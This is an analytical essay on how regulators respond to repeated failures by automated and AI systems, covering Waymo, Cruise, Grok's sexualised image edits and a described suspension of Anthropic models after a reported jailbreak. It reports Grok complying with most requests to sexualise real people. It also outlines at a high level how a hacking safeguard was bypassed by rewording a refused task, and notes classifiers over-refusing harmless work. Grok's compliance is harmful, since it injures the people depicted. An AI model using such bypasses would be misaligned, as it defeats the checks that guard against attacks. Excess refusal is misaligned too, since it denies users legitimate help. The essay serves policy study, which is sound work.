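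The rules for lifting a restriction are loose. A company applies by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. A company adding freeways to its permit for the first time must submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles, but the rules set no minimum for a company that has already failed on freeways.

After the failures in May, Waymo mostly decided for itself when to return to freeways. It told Quartz (2026) that it had "voluntarily restricted" its freeway driving, and its own safety committee set the conditions for returning. On 14 August the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's taxi regulator, approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area that the DMV had already allowed (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The service was growing before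 anyone outside Waymo had publicly confirmed that the repair lasted. The repair needed what bank supervisors call validation, and the autumn entries began more than three months after the first cars went back.

A proper test looks feasible. Waymo may still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By the rule of three, 3,000 closures without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If a car meets a closure every 100 miles, that takes 300,000 miles, which 50 cars driving 300 miles a day could cover in 20 days. The DMV would have to count it as a failure whenever the specialist took over to stop a car entering a closure. It should also spread the testing over several months to cover different weather and kinds of roadworks. When it lets the cars return,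 it should start with a small number.

In late November Waymo was still developing its remedy for the closed-lane recall, so the restriction seemed unlikely to end soon.

### Cruise's crash and the missing twenty feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her before it stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

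Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and they learned about the dragging only from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The DMV received the full recording on 13 October, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, effective immediately. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

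In August, before this crash, a Cruise robotaxi had collided with a fire engine. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. But the October suspension did not depend on the number of failures or on a failed repair.

The evidence about the video was mixed. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise paid to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, sometimes over a bad internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find a deliberate plan to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The report, which went to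 NHTSA, left out the dragging. The admission makes the DMV's distrust look justified, though it doesn't prove what DMV officials saw on 3 October.

Cruise stopped all its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension, and in November it recalled 950 of them for a software update meant to prevent another dragging. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month, and in December the company cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. By then, Cruise had still not regained its California driverless permits. The suspension was legally temporary but had much the same effect as a revocation, although GM might have given up on such an expensive business anyway.

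### Recurrence, severity and candour

The DMV had different kinds of evidence against the two companies, and each kind supports a different response.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What should end the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure again after a repair (Waymo) | The developer cannot yet tell whether its repair works | How often the capability fails | A repair that passes a long test in real use |
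| One very severe failure (Cruise) | How much harm the capability can do | Whether it will happen again | A known cause and a tested correction |
| Withheld information (Cruise) | Officials cannot rely on the developer's evidence | Whether the product is unsafe | Direct access to records, and a period of accurate reporting |

When a failure recurs after a repair, it is the best evidence that a developer can't handle that particular problem. Before the June update, Waymo could say that it had found a fault and would fix it. Waymo was then confident enough in the repair to return to freeways, but in October its cars entered closed lanes again. The DMV learned that the cars still had the fault and that Waymo had misjudged its repair.

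The crash's severity alone would have been a poor reason to suspend Cruise's whole service for long. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. American drivers kill more than one person per 100 million miles and seriously injure many more, so even one such crash every 10 million miles wouldn't prove that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. It was reasonable to suspend the service for a few weeks while engineers looked for the cause, and Cruise had a fix by early November.

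The correction couldn't restore the DMV's trust, though. An authority depends on the developer for nearly everything it knows about a system, including the mileage, the video and the estimate of how often a crash would recur. If the developer leaves out the worst part of a crash, the authority has to doubt the rest of the developer's evidence. A lack of candour can therefore justify suspending a whole service even when the dangerous fault affects only one manoeuvre. But the authority needs good proof that the developer withheld something, because a bad connection in a meeting can look like concealment. The DMV should have kept a record of exactly what it was shown.

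The DMV has not publicly accused Waymo of hiding anything, which helps explain why Waymo lost access to one type of road and Cruise lost access to all of them. The two decisions look consistent if an authority considers what the companies disclosed as well as the injuries. But most of the evidence for Waymo's return to freeways will come from its own logs, so the DMV will need some way to check it. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. The DMV has warned that repeated or severe violations can lead to "incremental enforcement actions", according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The notices won't show how many closures the cars pass safely, but officials can compare the failures in them with those the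 company reports.

A company can also lose a permit for bad management unrelated to its software. In May 2022 the DMV revoked the permit that let Pony.ai, another robotaxi developer, test cars with safety drivers, because the company had failed to monitor those drivers' driving records. Six months earlier the DMV had suspended Pony.ai's separate permit for driverless testing after a car hit a road divider and a street sign in Fremont, injuring no one. The revocation was much easier to justify from documents than a judgment about software would have been, because officials only had to compare the drivers' records with the company's response. But it was poor evidence of how well the cars could drive. Pony.ai needed to start checking its drivers to fix the problem, and safer software would not have helped.

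## Grok: limits on image editing after repeated abuse

Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, posted its pictures in public. Outsiders therefore had much better evidence about it than about Waymo's cars, because only Waymo knows how many construction zones they passed safely. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress strangers in photographs, and it produced millions of sexualised images before X restricted it. Indonesia and Malaysia responded by blocking the whole chatbot within days. Britain and the European Union, faced with the same facts, opened investigations that had produced no decision months later.

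### What Grok would do

A user could reply to someone else's photograph with a short request, and Grok would post an altered version underneath, where anyone reading the thread could see it. The people in the photographs had no say in this. Simple requests were enough to sexualise pictures of women and children, according to AFP's *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok over sexual AI deepfakes* (2026).

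xAI seems to have put little effort into preventing this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that only two or three people worked on preventing major harms for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X. The New York Times made its own estimate for nearly the same period. Both used AI models to sort the images.

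| | Campaign group | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 days to 8 January 2026 | 9 days to 8 January 2026 |
| Images that Grok posted | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Share sexualised | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | 3 million, of anyone | 1.8 million, of women |

The two estimates differ partly because the newspaper counted only women and tried to be conservative. With a sample of 20,000, sampling error is small for the larger figures, and they depend much more on how "sexualised" is defined.

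The campaign group also estimated that 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. That figure comes from about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle calls it "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats an estimate as a minimum. Some of the images may also fall outside the legal definition, and age is hard to judge from a picture.

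Euronews (2026) reports that Grok made millions of "non-consensual sexually explicit images", but neither count measured consent. The counts included people in swimwear or underwear, and some users were editing pictures of themselves or inventing people. An authority could estimate the share of sexualised images that showed real people without their apparent consent, to within about four percentage points, by having its staff read the original requests behind only 500 randomly chosen images.

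But it could act without a precise answer. Even if only one in 100 of the three million images was an unlawful picture of a real person, Grok made about 30,000 of them in 11 days, which is more than any plausible acceptable failure rate would allow.

### Three fixes in two weeks

X announced its fixes quickly, and each one left a large gap.

| January 2026 | What X announced | What it left open |
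|---|---|---|
| First days | Penalties for users who make illegal images | Everything Grok could do before |
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers can edit images in public replies | Subscribers, and free users in the chatbot's own window |
| 14 January | Grok's public account will no longer put real people in revealing clothing, and X will block such images where they are illegal | Countries where they are legal and, at first, Grok's separate app |

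X first treated the abuse as the users' responsibility. It said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The paywall reduced the number of people who could misuse the function in public but did not make Grok refuse. Only the third measure changed what Grok would do. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, expects regulators to ask why X had not built in such limits from the start.

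X had made at least two bad decisions by 9 January, if we count them the way California counts a doctor's negligent acts. It released the image-editing function without adequate safeguards, and it sold access to the function after the complaints.

Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the people pictured had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. On 27 and 28 January, well after the third fix, it complied with 29 of 43. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or similar requests, so a working safeguard was possible.

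The drop from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance, but 43 requests were enough to show that the fix had not worked in the chatbot's own window. By the rule of three, showing that Grok complied with fewer than one such request in 100 would take 300 refusals in a row. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated Reuters' finding in October, but the tests date from January and are weak evidence of how Grok behaved by the autumn.

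Reuters also found that Grok's public account was posting much less. This was an improvement, because abusive images posted publicly humiliate people in front of an audience. But outsiders could not count the images people made in private, so further evidence about the abuse had to come from tests or from xAI's own logs.

### Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia

The authorities used different laws, which largely determined how much of the service they could reach.

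| Authority | Legal test | Scope | What would end the measure or case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | An online service must not contain or help to spread prohibited content | The chatbot | Written commitments, followed by checks |
| Malaysia | Nobody may use online services to spread obscene or grossly offensive content | The chatbot | Effective safeguards |
| Britain | X must take proportionate measures against illegal content | X, including Grok on X | A final decision |
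| European Commission | X must assess and reduce serious risks from its service | X, including Grok on X | A decision, or commitments that the Commission accepts |
| California | Companies must not make or spread the unlawful images | The unlawful images | Evidence that xAI has stopped, and a resolution of past violations |

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Politis' *'X' Rated* describes both as complete bans on Grok, although X stayed available. Malaysia's regulator had sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January asking for effective safeguards. The companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images, which the regulator considered inadequate. Its evidence for the block was therefore both the abuse and the poor response to its two warnings.

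Blocking the whole chatbot also stops people from using it to write letters or check facts. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, says it would rarely ask a court to block a site, partly because of the effect on freedom of expression. A limit on editing photographs of real people would have restricted lawful users much less.

But neither government could switch off one function on xAI's servers. They could ask xAI to do it or cut off access within their own borders, and Malaysia asked before it blocked access. The blocks were short and easy to reverse, so they needed less proof than a permanent ban. They would have been much harder to defend if they had also covered X. Some users could get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a person seem to be in another country.

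The conditions for restoring access to Grok were weaker than the case for blocking it. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days, because X said it had introduced the safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X sent a letter listing its improvements. It promised to keep testing Grok and to block it again if the abuse resumed. Neither government appears to have published a maximum failure rate that Grok had to stay within.

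Reuters' second round of tests began four days after Malaysia's block ended. The results show that X's general assurances deserved little trust, but they don't prove that Grok was still failing in Malaysia, because the reporters were in the United States and Britain and X's limits vary by country. BABL AI's *Ofcom Opens Probe into X as Global Regulators Move Against Grok* mentions a similar promise in India, where officials said X had "accepted its mistake" and pledged stronger safeguards.

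An authority can still reasonably restore access quickly if it treats the return as a trial. Malaysian officials could have tested Grok 300 times on photographs of volunteers before lifting the block, then repeated the tests each month. Nine reporters ran nearly 100 tests in about five days, so the first round would not have delayed lawful users for long.

### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. It welcomed X's third fix but sensibly kept the investigation open, since the fix doesn't settle whether X had already broken the law.

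The Online Safety Act requires X to assess the risk of illegal content and to take proportionate measures against it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator must have "reasonable grounds to believe" that X has failed in a duty before it issues a provisional finding, and that X can then respond before the final decision. Because the duties concern X's precautions, Ofcom doesn't have to prove any particular number of illegal images.

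The Act covers images that users share on X, but generally not images that someone makes alone in the separate Grok app. Ofcom therefore concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the app, even though the same model could produce the same images on X. Ofcom can require age checks if the app makes pornography, to keep children from seeing it, but these checks don't protect the people shown in the images.

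Ofcom's researchers examined X and Grok on X in February and March using accounts the regulator controlled, according to its *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated). The October update on the case gave no results for Grok's image editing, but it reported that some users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography on X. X changed its systems immediately, and Ofcom then set aside the child-protection duties, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content.

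Narrowing the case probably saves time, and Ofcom can reopen the matter. But Ofcom said little about how it had tested the change or how long it had lasted. Ofcom has a better model in its separate dealings with X over hate and terrorist content. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom accepted commitments from X in May. X must now report its performance every quarter, and it met the agreed speed targets in the first report. For Grok, Ofcom could ask how many requests to sexualise real people it received and what share it refused, then check those figures with its own tests.

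If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Blocking X requires a court order, and the court must consider it appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. Ofcom has responded to the pattern of abuse, but by October, nine months after opening the case, it had not issued even a provisional finding. The public has so far learned little through British law about whether the January repairs worked.

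### The Commission's case

On 14 January the European Commission promised to use its full powers if X's changes proved ineffective, according to Reuters' *EU will carefully assess X’s promised changes to Grok, spokesperson says* (2026). On 26 January an official was still unconvinced by the changes, Rankin reports in *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images* (2026), and the Commission opened formal proceedings that day.

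The European Commission had no direct power yet over AI systems like Grok, as heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* explains, so it used the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs large online platforms. The DSA requires X to assess and reduce serious risks from its service, and to send the Commission a special risk report before launching a function that critically changes those risks. IT-Online reproduces the Commission's explanation of these duties.

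Officials can check mostly from documents whether a company met its reporting duties, as California's DMV did with Pony.ai's driver records. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". If X also sent no special report about image editing, the Commission could prove that breach without knowing how many images Grok had made. To prove that X's safeguards were inadequate, the Commission would need more evidence, including how they performed.

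The Commission can impose interim measures if X doesn't make meaningful adjustments. X's partial fixes probably weakened the case for such measures, although Reuters showed that the fixes left much undone. A developer can delay action for months this way, because the authority has to assess each new promise.

Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on 3 December 2026. An earlier DSA case against X took almost two years to produce a fine of €120 million. In a case against Meta about scam advertisements, the Commission took more than two and a half years to reach even preliminary findings, which it announced on 3 December. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that a single infringement can justify a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and that the size of the fine depends partly on whether the infringement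 recurred.

### California's demand

JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X* lists California among several jurisdictions acting against AI deepfakes. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January, citing the many reports of abuse. Two days later he sent the company a letter demanding that it stop making and distributing the unlawful images, and gave it five days to show what it had done in response. He relied on state laws against sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and unfair business practices.

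This was the narrowest response because it left lawful image editing and the rest of the chatbot alone. It was also only a demand, so if xAI had refused, Bonta would have had to sue and prove the violations in court. In February he said the investigation was continuing and that stopping would not excuse what the company had already done. That principle is sound for a penalty, but whether Grok may keep editing photographs should depend more on how it behaves now.

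### Whether the users are to blame

X's first defence is partly persuasive. The user chooses the photograph, writes the request and usually knows whether the person agreed. People have long been able to make similar pictures with ordinary editing software, and nobody blames the software company for all of them. British law has also made users more clearly responsible. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one.

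Grok edited the pictures itself, and its public account published them. xAI could refuse a whole class of requests at once, while the police would have to trace thousands of users, many of them anonymous or abroad, after the pictures had spread. Reuters' reporters also got Grok to comply without tricking it.

An authority could divide the blame by how hard the user had to work to get the harmful image. The developer should answer for fulfilling obviously harmful requests. A user who spends hours disguising a request deserves most of the blame the first time it works, but once the method is widely known, the developer should answer for later uses of it. Under this test, nearly all the abuse in early January counts against xAI.

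### The EU ban on nudification

The EU has since adopted a rule that applies without proof that a developer has failed repeatedly. The European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed on it in May 2026, as part of a wider change to the AI Act described in the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The rule covers sexual and intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives 2 December as the date it began to apply.

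According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the agreement prohibits placing an AI system on the EU market to create such content, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. Another part of the ban applies to those who use AI systems.

If an app is advertised as a clothes remover, the authority can prove its case from the advertisement. Grok has many other purposes, so the second prohibition matters more for it. If testers sent a general image editor 100 plain requests to undress a real person and it complied with 30, the authority could reasonably conclude from one afternoon of testing that the editor's safety measures were inadequate. It would not have to show that anyone had complained or that an earlier repair had failed. If the editor refused all 100 and someone later found an elaborate way around the filter, the developer would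 have a much better defence.

The ban cannot be used to punish what Grok did in January, because it did not yet apply. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that the DSA covers AI tools built into large platforms but not separate nudification apps, which the ban can cover. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, told Euronews that people had seen a gap in the law on deepfakes.

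Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not vigorously enforced the ones it had. That criticism is largely fair for Grok on X, because the Commission already had a way to act, but it is weaker for separate apps. The ban also needs enforcement, and *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that a national regulator said before the final vote that Europe had not fully settled how national authorities and the EU's AI Office would share the work. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but a large fine deters little if nobody is clearly responsible for testing the products.

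Some campaigners want to go further. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* argues for banning AI that can be used to create sexual deepfakes, including general-purpose software such as face-swapping apps. Taken literally, that could ban many lawful photo editors, because almost any capable one can be misused. Requiring reasonable safety measures is a better rule, though it could also block legitimate edits. A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so a cautious developer may refuse every edit that would need consent, including one for a swimwear shop whose model has agreed to it. That loss is much less serious than the harm to people who never agreed, and the shop can still use a human editor.

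## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a suspension after one reported failure

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon reported getting past a safeguard on Fable, a model then only days old. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, shut both off for everyone. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days. The government did not publish how often the safeguard failed, a figure that a regulator could give after sending an image editor 100 test requests.

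### From launch to return

Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of trusted organisations, for use in defending computer systems. It released Fable to the public with extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking.

| June 2026 | What happened |
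|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump orders agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme for advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter, and Anthropic shuts off both models |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington |
| 23 June | A customer with employees in Canada sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos again |
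| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls, and Fable returns the next day |

The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign staff, could have access. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for Americans too.

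The order didn't fit the danger very well. An American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable but a French hospital could not, because Commerce was using an export law and so restricted access by nationality.

Commerce restored Mythos first, even though it has fewer safeguards. That was reasonable, because officials could choose who used it. It is less clear why the first letter covered Mythos, since the reported problem was a way around Fable's safeguards and Anthropic had already limited Mythos to trusted partners.

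### What an "is informed" letter does

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports through public rules, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered nearly everyone who is not American.

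It relied on two legal grounds. The first, in BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, applies if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other countries. BIS doesn't have to show that an item has reached them, and the rule sets no threshold for an unacceptable risk. If the company applies for a licence, BIS presumes that it should refuse the application.

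The second was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The section reproduced by FindLaw lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies, including by informing a single person. But several agencies must first identify the technology as essential to national security, through a process that includes a public comment period. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the letter had no interagency review and didn't need one. He was comparing such letters with licence applications, and didn't address in that answer whether the government had ever formally identified these models as an emerging technology.

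It is also doubtful that using an AI model over the internet counts as an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A user sends Fable a question and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival can partly copy a model by collecting huge numbers of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak, because the same rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in America as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the program's source code.

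A company subject to export controls has very little protection, because Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts those controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the protections in section 558(c).

| | Ordinary federal licence | "Is informed" letter |
|---|---|---|
| Before the measure | Written notice of the facts and a chance to comply, with exceptions for safety and wilful violations | Nothing required |
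| Hearing | Usually before revocation | Informal, afterwards, and only if the head of BIS agrees |
| Deadline for a decision | Varies | "A reasonable time" |
| Court review | Includes whether the decision was arbitrary | The usual statutory review doesn't apply, though a court may still hear other claims |

A company has 45 days to appeal under BIS's *Part 756*, and the order normally stays in force meanwhile. The appeal goes to Under Secretary Kessler, whose boss, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had signed the letter. The episode also ended in less than half of the 45 days, so Anthropic, like the horse trainer in *Barry v. Barchi*, could serve its full suspension before anyone independent looked at the evidence.

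ACUS, the federal body that advises on administrative procedure, concluded in 1991 that the exemption was unnecessary and that Congress should repeal it.

### How serious the failure was

According to CyberScoop, the government reasoned that if American researchers could get around Fable's safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. The worry was reasonable, since Anthropic itself had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities and held an earlier version back from wide release. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, says that several other companies had also reported jailbreaks, meaning ways of getting a model past its safeguards. It adds that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The administration thought Anthropic hadn't responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce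 Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic called the finding narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and says many could find the same flaws and all could write the same demonstration. Its first statement, on 12 June, had mentioned only minor flaws that were already known, not the demonstration.

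Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the researchers' paper because Anthropic asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denies that the paper describes a bypass at all. Fable refused one request, then did related repair work when the researchers reworded the task, and they had to do several further steps by hand. Moussouris thinks defenders need this kind of help. But she also told the Washington Examiner, as reported in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that the researchers had been trying to get past the safeguards.

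Part of this dispute is only about the word "bypass". Anthropic sets its classifiers to refuse many harmless requests so that a dangerous one is less likely to get through. Fable did something its classifiers were supposed to block, so a safeguard failed, but that doesn't show that anyone got dangerous help.

The more important disagreement is about how much harm a suspension would prevent. Both sides could have agreed about what Fable did and still reasonably disagreed about whether to suspend it. Suppose users would lose 10 units of value during a suspension. If Fable's safeguards are badly broken and hackers can't get similar help elsewhere, the suspension might prevent 100 units of harm. Under the earlier formula, the government should suspend Fable if it is more than 9% sure that the safeguards are badly broken (10/110). If hackers can get nearly the same help from other models, the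 suspension might prevent only 5 units of harm, and the government should be about 67% sure before suspending it (10/15).

Anthropic's tests support the second set of numbers, but the company had a great deal to gain from that result. Reproducing a few outputs also doesn't show how far a skilled attacker could take the same technique. Moussouris is a better witness because she says Anthropic isn't paying her (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison, 2026), though Anthropic did choose her. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the controls. The letter shows how much they valued the models, but Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the paper.

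### What the public could check

The government didn't publish its letter, but Bloomberg obtained it and printed it four days later. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says the letter cited the risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries. Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times (2026), says Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true because the letter named a legal risk without giving facts to support it.

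The researchers' paper and the government's technical assessment remained private. Kessler said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. But when a congresswoman asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of Commerce.

It also isn't clear whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable before its release, and that officials contacted the company on the day of the letter. If that is right, Anthropic had hours at most to fix it. If officials raised the problem earlier and Anthropic dismissed it, the suspension looks much more reasonable.

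Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked when officials first raised their concerns, whether they had given Anthropic the facts and time to fix the problem, what standard of evidence they had used, and whether they had tested other models against it. These are good questions for any summary suspension, and Commerce should have been able to answer most of them on the day it acted.

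### The terms of return

Lutnick's letter of 30 June based the return on three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards for current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. As Spencer Fane points out, the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

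Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic's account doesn't include the test results.

Blocking 99% of attempts is good but not conclusive, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch someone who kept trying. The 99% figure also covers only the technique in the report, so in the bank supervisors' terms, it helps to verify the repair. Validating the repair would require skilled testers to try new techniques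 for some months, though Anthropic has begun inviting outside researchers to submit them.

The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic gives no rate, but even a low one can affect many people. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt at misuse, and the classifier blocks 99% of those attempts and 1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 99 attempts at misuse and 999 harmless requests. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, so users still get an answer, though often a worse one. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful for defence, and she seems to have been at least partly right.

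The test for ending a suspension should take excessive refusals into account. If a developer can end a suspension simply by making its model refuse more, the model will refuse too much, and the authority will have replaced a small risk of misuse with a daily nuisance for programmers.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic argued that the industry had no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak is, so governments had no standard for when to act. It drafted a four-factor scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

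| Factor | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

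On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two and probably fairly low on the third, given the manual steps. The fourth is less favorable to the company, because researchers found the technique within days and the press then described it publicly.

The factors are sensible, and together they are much more informative than a count of jailbreaks. But Anthropic wrote the first draft just after losing 18 days of sales, and the first factor is the defence it had used in June. Oddly, the same capability can count for less under that factor as time passes. IT Brief New Zealand describes Anthropic's example: a model that found the notorious Log4Shell software flaw before anyone knew about it would have given attackers an enormous advantage, but a model that finds it today gives them none.

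This is reasonable for one old flaw, but when it is applied to whole models, each careless release lowers the score of every later jailbreak. If one developer sells a model that helps with serious attacks, its rivals can say that their failures add nothing new. An authority that used the scale would have to act against the careless developer first, or the standard would fall to that of the worst product on the market.

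The scale also omits whether the developer has already failed to fix the same fault and how quickly it responded, both of which an authority would want to know. The June outline doesn't specify what score should lead to a suspension. The authority should set that threshold itself and have someone other than the developer do the scoring.

### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them to other partners. Nothing in the section on this scheme, the order says, authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

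Critics from opposite political camps think the government created a licensing system anyway. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, cites OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, which went only to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary scheme in August but kept it secret. The libertarian Cato Institute considers the arrangement worse in some ways than formal licensing, because an agency like the FDA has to give reasons and allow appeals.

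The Center for American Progress goes too far, as a matter of law, in calling the export controls a stark contradiction of the order. The clause limits only its own section, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers. A developer that releases a model without asking also breaks no law, so this isn't strictly licensing.

In practice the critics have a strong case. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. Few companies would risk a worldwide shutdown to find out whether he meant it. Companies therefore bear most of the burdens of a licence without the notice and hearing that usually come with one.

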